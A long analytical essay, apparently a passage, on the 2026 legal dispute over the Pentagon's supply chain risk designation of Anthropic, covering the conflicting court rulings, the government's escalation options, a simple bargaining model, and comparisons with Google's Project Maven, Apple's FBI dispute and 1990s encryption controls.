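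Henderson also warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor poses a certain risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" on how a product works, if the Pentagon considers those restrictions unreasonable. The Pentagon could then treat an ordinary disagreement over terms as a security threat. The majority could reply that the designation still has to rest on a reasonable national security concern, but a supplier would lose business before it could challenge the designation in court, and the court would be deferential to the government.

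### Can both rulings be right?

The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with the result in California, because Section 3252 requires an adversary and Section 4713 does not. That explains why the courts read the two statutes differently, but it doesn't fully explain why they disagreed about the Pentagon's reasons for acting. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same negotiation. Lin found that Hegseth would not have acted as he did without Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal to accept contract terms.

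The courts examined different sets of measures, which removes some of the conflict between their rulings. A refusal to accept terms could justify removing Claude from Pentagon systems without justifying a ban at the housing finance agency. Even so, a government that designates a company partly for its speech and partly for its terms could win or lose depending on which statute it cites and which court hears the case.

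The courts also described Anthropic's restrictions differently. Lin treated the limits on Pentagon work as purely contractual, while the D.C. majority emphasised restrictions that Anthropic "encodes" into Claude. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Claude Gov has some trained refusals as well as a written policy. But it's unclear how reliably the model would refuse the two uses in dispute. If it would usually comply, the restrictions that caused the dispute were mostly in the written policy, and the majority's concern about encoded restrictions applies better to Claude's other refusals.

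### Three suppliers under the two readings

The cases below are hypothetical, and neither court has ruled on them. They illustrate how the judges' reasoning might apply to other companies. Suppose three suppliers each openly tell the Pentagon that it may not use their model to select and attack targets without human approval. They differ only in how they enforce the rule.

**The first supplier trains its model to refuse.** As Lin reads Section 3252, officials could not designate this company without a reason to expect hidden sabotage, because the Pentagon knows what the model will refuse and can test it before deployment.

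As the D.C. majority reads Section 4713, the supplier is in much the same position as Anthropic, because it has designed the model to deny the Pentagon a function. Its best defence is the contract, since Katsas wrote about functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary". If the contract rules out autonomous targeting, the supplier can argue that the model's refusal blocks nothing the Pentagon has paid for. However, "deems" gives weight to the Pentagon's own view of the contract, and Anthropic's written restrictions did not protect the company.

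The same reasoning could apply to any model with built-in refusals, including models from companies on good terms with the government. A model that refuses to help design a nerve agent also denies its user a function, so the majority's definition covers that refusal. The Pentagon would be unlikely to object to it, and a court might find an objection unreasonable, but the supplier would depend on those judgments for protection.

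**The second supplier runs classifiers on its own servers.** The model itself would help with the attack, but the classifiers block the request. The supplier can change them while the Pentagon is using the model, which is close to the power Michael wrongly said Anthropic had. The supplier would therefore lose one of the arguments that helped Anthropic most before Lin. It could still argue from the statute, because using a control the customer has agreed to is very different from an adversary's sabotage.

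This supplier may be more exposed than Anthropic under the majority's reading. A classifier that blocks requests directly controls how the service operates, and the fear of a model "shutting down unexpectedly" fits a remote system better than a fixed model that the Pentagon has already tested. OpenAI, which the Pentagon has not designated, describes its own arrangement in similar terms. Henderson's reading would probably also cover a supplier that secretly tightened a classifier to stop a mission it had agreed to support, since she was concerned with deception.

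**The third supplier has only a written usage policy.** Its model does whatever the user asks, and the supplier can't see what that is. Lin's reading protects this supplier most clearly. The majority's reading should protect it too, because a written policy doesn't change how the model works.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, the statute covers what a person "may" do, and Anthropic could train its next model to refuse. Second, Henderson thought the majority's reasoning also covered contractual restrictions that a company can enforce, which might include a threat to end the licence. Michael took an even broader view in his CNBC interview of 20 November. Freedom Bunker quotes him objecting to the ban on weapons development in Anthropic's terms by asking, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" That is a sensible reason to buy from another supplier,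 but it does not identify any manipulation of the product. RedState also reports that Anthropic did allow the military to use Claude for weapons development.

On Henderson's reading, none of the three would be a supply chain risk while it acted openly.

If the D.C. ruling stands, suppliers will have a legal reason to prefer written limits to technical ones. That would be bad for safety, because a company with only a written policy may never learn that a customer has broken it. Suppliers could reduce the legal risk of technical limits by listing a model's refusals in the contract and having the Pentagon test and accept them before deployment. The Pentagon could still designate such a company, but it could less easily claim that a refusal was unexpected.

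### Where the cases stand

In her August ruling in the California case, Lin rejected the government's request to send the designation back to the Pentagon while leaving it in force. She found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction, partly because the government was still defending its measures and would not agree to give them up. She left the terms of relief to a separate order. The Pentagon can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. The August decision was still in effect in late September, according to PJ Media.

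The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision, which came in September, so that reason for delay is gone. Any appeal of the August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit.

The California victory helps Anthropic less while the other designation remains in effect. The victory protects the company's access to civilian agencies and to contractors' private business. But under the D.C. ruling, as myMotherLode notes, the Pentagon can stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The Justice Department's assurance about using Claude to write software covered only Section 3252, so contractors can't safely rely on it now.

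In Washington, Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the majority's rule "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors". The argument extends to "others" because Section 4713 is not limited to the Pentagon. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and earlier cases.

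The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to accept, because the majority's definition could cover nearly any supplier whose product won't perform some task. Morse predicts that the full court will rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panels that had sided with the executive.

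The petition was apparently still undecided in early December. If the full court took the case, it would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment, but the designation would remain in force unless the court also suspended it.

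## How far could a dispute escalate?

The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld is not the harshest measure a government can take against an AI developer. An escalation is a sequence in which each side answers the other's move with a costlier one. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government took several of the steps open to it and threatened or discussed harsher ones. From mildest to harshest, they are:

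| Step | Legal basis | What happened in 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not renewing a contract | None needed, because the agreement runs out | The Pentagon cancelled first | Slow: Anthropic's two-year agreement would have run until about July 2027 |
| Cancelling it | The contract's own terms | The Pentagon and the GSA both did so | Claude can still reach the government inside other companies' products |
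| Government-wide ban | The president's authority over federal agencies | Trump ordered one on 27 February | The First Amendment: Judge Lin found unlawful retaliation |
| Exclusion from contractors' work | Sections 3252 and 4713 | Hegseth used both | Neither statute covers contractors' private business |
| Compulsion | Defense Production Act, Title I | Hegseth threatened it but did not use it | It may not cover a product the company doesn't offer |
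| Control or nationalisation | A deal with the company, or an act of Congress | Trump talked of taking stakes | A stake may bring no control, and a seizure would need Congress |

Governments don't have to take these steps in order. Hegseth threatened compulsion before the Pentagon had cancelled anything, and on 27 February his exclusion order came 87 minutes after Trump's ban. The government skipped non-renewal, which would have ended the relationship with the least damage to either side.

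The Commerce Department's export order in June may have been unrelated to the contract dispute, and it came from a regulator, so it doesn't fit neatly on the list. In one respect it was harsher than the procurement measures, because it led Anthropic to withdraw two models from its private customers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the order.

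### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thinks Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the act, which contains two different powers. One lets the government have its orders filled first for something a company already sells. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. The other lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. It has rarely used that power otherwise, so its limits are largely untested.

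The legal position depends on what the government demands. It could demand Claude without the contractual restrictions, leaving the model unchanged. The government would argue that this is the same product on different terms, and that the words "upon such conditions" cover it. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of its service, and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. The Act's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, though he quotes another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who thinks neither side has "a slam dunk".

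The government could also demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its refusals. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Congress never clearly said that the Act covers products a company does not already make. The order would also raise a free speech question, because courts have not settled whether a developer expresses its own values when it trains a model. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, described Hegseth's threat as an attempt to make a company "redesign the safety architecture of its product". That description fits the retraining demand, but Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon more likely wanted only to change the contract.

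Removing the written limits, the demand that is easier to defend in court, would also have given the Pentagon most of what it wanted. Only the model's own refusals could then have blocked a use, and retraining would have been necessary only if those refusals were reliable. An order would have been less useful for later models, because a company's researchers can resign even if the government compels the company to perform a contract.

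Refusing the order would have carried criminal penalties, so if Hegseth had issued it, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a court to suspend it within days. Rozenshtein points out that the threat could work even if Hegseth would have lost that case, as long as it was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Legal uncertainty helped him, because Anthropic couldn't be sure of winning either. Anthropic did not give in, and by the evening of 27 February, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the designation.

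The Act also has a political limit, because Congress has to keep renewing it. The last extension that Rozenshtein mentions ran through September 2026. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the administration has since turned to the Act to raise fuel production. That plan relies on funding under the Act, so it doesn't show whether the powers to compel are still in force.

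### Part-ownership and nationalisation

In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Anthropic was not taking part. Trump returned to the idea in an interview with TIME, saying "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

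This seems to have been mainly about sharing the profits from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who rarely agrees with Trump, wanted to go further than the fund. But a company may also give up a stake under pressure. The chipmaker Intel agreed to give the government 10 percent of its shares in August 2025, days after Trump called for its chief executive to resign. By late November 2026 the administration held stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven says it acquired them without approval from Congress. He objects that a government should be a neutral referee, and that a referee who owns part of one team has a reason to favour it. The conflict would be worse in AI, because the government would own part of companies it also buys from, tests and regulates.

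Buying shares in Anthropic wouldn't necessarily give the government control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a structure in which the founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters and a separate trust elects the majority of the board.

To take control of a company against its founders' wishes, the government would have to nationalise it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus. The legal obstacles are large. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and investors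 valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars in November. Nationalisation is therefore a remote threat, at least without authorisation from Congress.

### What a company can do in return

A developer has four main responses, and all of them are weaker than the government's harsher steps.

Publicity takes little effort and can win support from customers and staff, but Anthropic's statements to the press were one of Michael's reasons for designating it.

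Anthropic's litigation worked in California but has so far failed in Washington. Having two designations helped the government because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes, it only had to win one case to create risks for everyone involved. If Anthropic had an even chance in each case and the results were unrelated, its chance of removing both designations would have been only one in four.

**Withdrawing service** is the step the Pentagon feared most, and Amodei promised not to take it. Anthropic could have refused to train new versions of its model or to help with the existing one, but Trump had threatened criminal consequences, so a withdrawal might have led directly to the government forcing the company to cooperate.

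**Moving work abroad** would be the hardest step. There's no sign that Anthropic threatened it. The Commerce Department can restrict foreigners' access to a model, as it did in June, so Anthropic might need the government's permission to take its best models abroad. The company is also tied to American suppliers. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, about $110 billion to Amazon and at least $125 billion to Google for computing capacity. It must make many of these payments even if it doesn't use the capacity.

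### How precautions turn into threats

In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, a neighbour takes this as preparation for an attack and arms too, and both end up less safe. Something similar can happen between a government and an AI lab.

The government fears losing a tool in the middle of an operation, so it demands permission for all lawful uses, requires continued service during a dispute, and reminds the supplier of its emergency powers. The company takes these precautions as a sign that officials will use force whenever they don't get their way. It fears that conceding now will invite coercion later, so it writes exceptions into the contract, keeps control of its safeguards, explains its position in public, and prepares to sue. These steps make the government think the supplier might desert it in wartime.

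This explains several turns in the 2026 dispute. Michael interpreted an offer to discuss exceptions by phone as a claim to approve operations. Anthropic warned on 27 February that the threatened designation would "set a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government". It then sued, which it regarded as self-defence. The same day, Michael said he saw little chance of reviving the talks, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026). He called the lawsuit an "expected reaction" and said it would not change the Pentagon's decision.

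Public statements also made it harder for either side to back down. Amodei had said he could not in good conscience agree, so a compromise would have damaged his standing with his staff. Hegseth and Trump would have looked weak if they had accepted even one of the company's exceptions after accusing it of betrayal and strong-arming.

However, if Judge Lin was right that officials wanted to make a public example of the company, some of the escalation was deliberate. Better communication can clear up a misunderstanding, but it does little when one side intends the harm.

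In its October prospectus, Anthropic still warned investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The risks it listed include investigations, selective enforcement and visa decisions that affect its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. Lawyers write such lists to protect a company from lawsuits, so the list doesn't show that Anthropic expects all of this to happen.

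### What the threat was worth

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract. Its annualised revenue in February 2026 was $14 billion, so the contract's $200 million ceiling equalled about five days of revenue. By October, government contracts made up less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

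The wider sanctions were much more dangerous. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reports that Anthropic told the court it could lose billions of dollars. A loss of $2 billion would be ten times the contract's ceiling and about seven weeks of revenue at the February rate. Anthropic had a reason to stress the harm because it was asking for urgent relief, and no court has established a figure.

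A simple model shows how a small contract can give a government a lot of leverage. A company that cares about its red lines will hold them if

B > C + pS

Here B is the value to the company of keeping its position, C is the value of the contract it would lose, S is the cost of the wider sanction, and p is the probability that the government imposes that sanction. In this model, the company loses the contract if it refuses and avoids both costs if it yields.

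Suppose, for illustration, that B is $0.5 billion, C is $0.2 billion and S is $2 billion. If the government can only end the contract, p is zero and the company holds firm, because 0.5 is greater than 0.2. If the government can also impose the wider sanction, the company holds firm only while 0.5 is greater than 0.2 + 2p, so it yields once p passes 15 percent. The government can therefore make the company yield with a threat that it will probably never carry out.

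The contract's value affects the threshold less than the size of the sanction does. If the contract were worth nothing, the threshold would rise only from 15 to 25 percent. If the company expected the courts to undo half of the damage from the sanction, S would fall to $1 billion and the threshold would double to 30 percent. A sanction of $5 billion would lower the threshold to 6 percent. The prospect of quick and reliable court review may therefore protect a lab's red lines more than a change in the contract's value would.

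Under the example's assumptions, Anthropic should have yielded. Hegseth had threatened the designation in person and set a deadline, so the company almost certainly put the risk at 15 percent or higher. If it put the risk at 50 percent, refusing to yield must have been worth more than $1.2 billion to it. If it was certain of the designation, refusing must have been worth more than $2.2 billion. Either Anthropic valued its red lines more highly than the example assumes, or it expected the courts to limit the damage.

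B can be large even if it includes no revenue. It includes keeping staff who would resign over a concession, avoiding the next demand, and preventing harm the company believes its model would cause. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects as well as those of shareholders. A company whose investors cared only about profit would probably have a lower B and give in sooner.

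#### Did the sanction hurt?

Anthropic's sales grew very fast after the designation. They reached $11.6 billion in April to June, up from $787 million a year earlier. The number of organisations spending at least $100,000 a year with the company rose from fewer than 1,000 to nearly 12,000, according to CNA. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports revenue of $16.96 billion in July to September, 47 percent more than in the previous quarter. Growth had slowed, but thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes this mainly to stronger competition from rival models.

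This is good evidence that the designation did not cripple the company, but weaker evidence about the size of S. Sales might have grown even faster without the dispute, and a $2 billion loss could go unnoticed in a quarterly total of $11.6 billion. The growth also came mostly from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, many of which do nothing for the Pentagon.

The sales figures also don't show the full effect of the sanction Hegseth announced in his post, because Judge Lin blocked it within a month. From April, Anthropic faced only the narrower Section 4713 designation. If contractors had spent a year believing the post, the losses might have been much greater.

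A larger company can be easier or harder to intimidate, depending on whether its customers and staff value its promises more as it grows. A $2 billion sanction was one seventh of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February. If a sanction still cost one seventh in May, when annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, S would be about $6.7 billion. With B and C unchanged, the company would yield once p passed 4.5 percent. If the value of holding had grown along with revenue, the threshold would instead be 22 percent.

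Anthropic can at least survive being wrong, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A startup with a few months of money left might lose the whole company.

Anthropic's stock market listing has given officials another way to hurt the company. On 20 November, when Michael repeated on CNBC that it was a supply chain risk, its shares were trading at around $87 before the market opened, down from the previous day's close of $97. Freedom Bunker reports that the shares were already falling, so he may not have caused any of the drop. Even Steve Bannon, a prominent supporter of Trump, complained about the timing.

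### What the public loses

A dispute removes some capability that the public pays for. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune. People had to choose and test replacements, then rebuild the work around them. The Pentagon has not published an estimate of the cost. The loss of capability is temporary if the new models are as good. Staff at civilian agencies also lost a tool, with no benefit to their own work.

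The effect on the number of suppliers is less clear. The Pentagon said in June that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", and it now has more suppliers than in February. But a company with firm red lines may decide not to bid, because the new agreements all allow lawful operational use. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute argued that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other companies how far the government will go to force changes to their products.

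If a dispute escalates, companies' candour about risks may suffer most, though the loss is hard to measure because nobody hears the warnings a company withholds. In November a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced models pose to the world when it urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the company's case, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). It's reasonable to take a company's warnings about its product seriously, but if those warnings help the government's case against it, lawyers will advise other companies to say less. Securities law still requires listed companies to tell investors about major risks, which is one reason Anthropic's prospectus devotes more than 90 pages to them, but private labs don't have the same duty.

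### The case that this is ordinary bargaining

Large buyers set terms, impose deadlines and threaten to switch suppliers. Nobody has a right to a Pentagon contract, and a department that never walked away from a negotiation would have to accept whatever its suppliers wanted. Anthropic also had leverage in February, when the military depended on Claude for classified work. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, welcomed the D.C. ruling as support for Hegseth's central point that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

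Other companies treat the government's goodwill as a normal condition of business. SpaceX told its investors that strong relationships with US agencies were critical, and that it could lose existing and future work if those relationships deteriorated. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune that anyone betting on AI companies should have expected government intervention.

There is also a case for threatening to use strong powers. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, says the existence of a possible power can be enough to achieve a result "through consultation without invoking the law". If a threat produces a settlement, the military gets its tool without months in court. On this view, the threat in February failed because Anthropic didn't believe it or didn't care enough about it.

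The comparison with an ordinary buyer works for the milder steps. A supermarket can stop stocking a brand of coffee, but it can't order its other suppliers to stop drinking it or force the roaster to deliver under threat of prosecution. Only a state has such powers, and Congress granted them for wars, shortages and sabotage. When officials use them to win an argument over contract terms, the company has to weigh those terms against its whole business. Hegseth's deadline and his threat to buy from someone else were hard bargaining, but his attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor's private business went beyond that.

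## What did earlier disputes do to technology companies' promises?

The promises that AI companies made during the 2026 dispute are only months old, so nobody can know yet how long they will last, but three older disputes give some idea. Google promised limits on military AI in 2018 after a staff revolt and dropped them less than seven years later. Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a phone in 2016 and still held that position nine years later. The software industry fought the US government over encryption through most of the 1990s.

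### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won an 18-month contract to work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. It took the work through another contractor, and the public learned of its role only in March 2018. Executives described the contract as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been about 0.2 percent of the 2017 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

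In a letter reprinted in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, Google's own employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured employees that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. They replied in the letter that the military could easily use it for both once Google had delivered it.

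More than 4,000 people signed the letter, which Fortune (2021) puts at roughly 4 percent of the workforce, and at least a dozen resigned. The signers had influence because Google needed skilled engineers, and they warned that Maven would make them harder to recruit. In April, according to Fortune (2018), Greene told staff that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. On 1 June she announced there would be "no follow-on to Maven", as Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports. Google worked on the project until the contract expired in March 2019.

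The AI Principles Google published that June promised less than the letter had asked for. The company said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It is unclear whether the principles ruled out Maven. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage helps an analyst choose a target, but Google could have argued that this did not "directly" facilitate injury.

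The principles seem to have influenced at least one decision. In October 2018 Google declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes Google's explanation that it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the necessary certifications. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* reports that Google also said it would have bid for parts of the contract if the Pentagon had allowed more than one supplier. Google may therefore have given up very little by following its principles.

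By 2021 Google was pursuing JEDI's successor. Business Insider reports that Greene's replacement, Thomas Kurian, told staff there was plenty of Pentagon work Google could do "with no conflict to Google's AI principles". In December 2022 Google won a share of the new $9 billion contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon splits $9 billion cloud computer network contract between 4 firms*). Google had returned to large-scale defence work more than two years before it changed the wording of its limits.

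On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. Pichai had reportedly hoped the principles would stand "the test of time", according to Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance*, but they lasted six years and eight months. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight" and says it will assess whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 principles already applied that test to technologies that might cause harm, but excluded weapons, which Google can now assess in the same way.

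Google gave its reasons in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, which doesn't mention the deleted limits. The company argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that common standards had developed since 2018, and that democracies should work with companies to lead a global competition. These are serious arguments for working with governments, but they don't explain why Google had to drop its ban on weapons. Fortune (2025) notes that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Google may have wanted to please the new administration or to compete for more defence contracts, but there is no public evidence that the government demanded the change.

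The employees who had won the promise were also less able to defend it. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said in an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that people had used to organise. Around a thousand people signed a letter against Google's 2026 agreement for classified work, but the company went ahead. Staff have since asked Google to restore the old pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let them refuse projects they find morally objectionable. In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned over the military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

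Greene now thinks leaving Maven was a mistake. "Refusing to engage doesn't change the outcome," she writes in an op-ed quoted in SAN's *Some AI companies have ethics, but those ethics might not matter*. "It removes you from it." She says that Google's contract explicitly excluded offensive targeting, and that the programme added it under later contractors. Palantir had stepped in soon after Google left.

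Greene was defending her own contract, and her description of it as a tool for tasks such as landmine detection is hard to reconcile with The Intercept's report that the Pentagon wanted to target air strikes better. No one can know whether the exclusion would have survived if Google had stayed. But she is right that the promise did not stop the military from getting the technology. It only governed what Google would build, and it did so for a while.

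### Apple and the FBI

Apple built part of its promise into its software. Until 2014 the company could extract data from a locked iPhone when police brought a warrant. That September it released software that encrypted most of the phone's data with a key derived from the user's passcode, and told customers that it could no longer bypass their passcodes.

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone owned by the county, which had employed one of the attackers. The county agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would stop the phone from erasing its data after ten wrong guesses, remove the growing delays between guesses, and remove the need to type each guess by hand. The phone's hardware takes about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so without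 those defences the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under 15 minutes. The FBI could not write the software itself because an iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed with a secret key.

The FBI had a strong case on the facts. It had a warrant and the owner's consent, and it said Apple could keep the software on its own premises and use it on this phone alone. It relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions. Apple replied that Congress had never given courts the power to make a company weaken its product, and that forcing engineers to write code violated the First Amendment. Apple also expected more requests. The Manhattan district attorney said he alone had about 175 phones he could not open.

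Apple had considerable leverage. Only Apple could sign the software, it could afford years of litigation, and customers worldwide had a reason to want it to win. The government wasn't threatening to take away business the company depended on. On 29 February a magistrate judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar government request in a drug case, though his ruling did not bind the court in California.

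On 21 March, the day before the California hearing, the government asked for a delay because someone outside the FBI had offered another way into the phone. A week later it said it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. No appeals court decided whether the order was lawful. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that one FBI unit had known of a contractor close to a solution when the government went to court, and that the FBI's units had communicated poorly with each other.

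Apple refused again in 2020, when the FBI wanted its help opening two phones belonging to a gunman who had attacked a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI eventually got into those without Apple's help too. But Apple's promise covered only locked phones. Apple held the keys to most customers' iCloud backups and gave police the contents when the law required it. Reuters reported in 2020 that, after the FBI complained, Apple had dropped a plan to encrypt those backups fully. Apple offered full encryption in late 2022. After the UK government reportedly ordered it to provide access, Apple kept its promise never to build a back door, but it withdrew full encryption from British customers in February 2025.

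### The encryption disputes of the 1990s

The US government had tried to settle the same question in 1993 by proposing the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy so that police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. Adoption was voluntary, but the government hoped its own purchases would make the chip standard. AT&T agreed to put it in a secure telephone.

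Few other customers wanted a phone whose keys the government kept. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how to bypass the system. Each call carried a field of data that police needed to find the right key, but the receiving chip checked that field with only a 16-bit checksum. A caller could try random fields until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then use the encryption without police being able to find the key. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996.

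Export controls gave the government much more leverage, because companies wanted to sell abroad. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 computers to find one in eight days. A company could make a strong product for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, or sell the weak one to everyone.

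Some companies made concessions. In 1996 Lotus began to sell a foreign version of Notes with 64-bit keys, but it let the NSA read 24 of the bits, leaving the agency only 40 to guess. From 1997 the government let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for police to obtain keys. That promise was a condition of a licence, and it lasted about as long as the government required it. The administration dropped the condition in September 1998, and in January 2000 it let companies export most retail encryption of any strength after a technical review.

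The government gave way mainly because the controls had stopped working. A 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. Internet commerce also depended on strong encryption, and Congress was considering bills to lift the controls. The government was also losing in court. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that encryption source code was protected speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government issued its new rules before the rehearing.

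Those rules have stayed broadly liberal for more than 25 years, far longer than Google's principles lasted. The companies' own resistance is harder to judge. RSA Security campaigned loudly against Clipper, but in 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had since paid it $10 million under a secret contract to make a flawed random number generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened anything. If the report is right, the NSA paid for the kind of access it had failed to get through Clipper.

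### How AI differs

Google could drop its limits by editing a web page, but Apple would have had to write and sign new software to break its promise on locked phones. Nobody could recall strong encryption once programmers around the world had copies. These cases suggest that a promise lasts longer when a company builds it into a product, as OpenAI claims to do with its safety stack.

But a developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards at any time, without the customer installing anything. OpenAI could loosen its classifiers as easily as it can tighten them, and outsiders might never notice, so technical safeguards of this kind are as easy to withdraw as a written policy. The version of Claude that Anthropic cannot alter after delivery is more like a phone that Apple has already sold, though the Pentagon will want newer versions and can ask for different terms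 each time. Keeping control also carries a risk. The FBI turned to Apple because the company could still sign software for a phone it had sold.

Substitutes also matter, but they helped different sides in these disputes. In the 1990s, foreign alternatives defeated the government's effort to keep a product from foreigners. In the Maven dispute, the government got the product it wanted from Palantir. The most advanced AI models have few possible suppliers, which should strengthen a company that refuses the government's terms, but only if most of the others refuse too. Anthropic lost this advantage in February 2026 because other suppliers were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already concluded that month that Anthropic's bargaining power was limited for this reason, according to *In its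 fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises of its existence* (Kahn, 2026).

These three cases show that a promise can outlast the conflict that produced it by years, and that a company can then abandon it without a new conflict. Google dropped its limits after the staff who had demanded them had lost influence, whereas Apple's customers still wanted secure phones. Three cases can't show how often such promises survive. They are also famous because companies or their employees resisted in public, so they leave out companies that complied without telling anyone, and the reports about RSA suggest there may be some.

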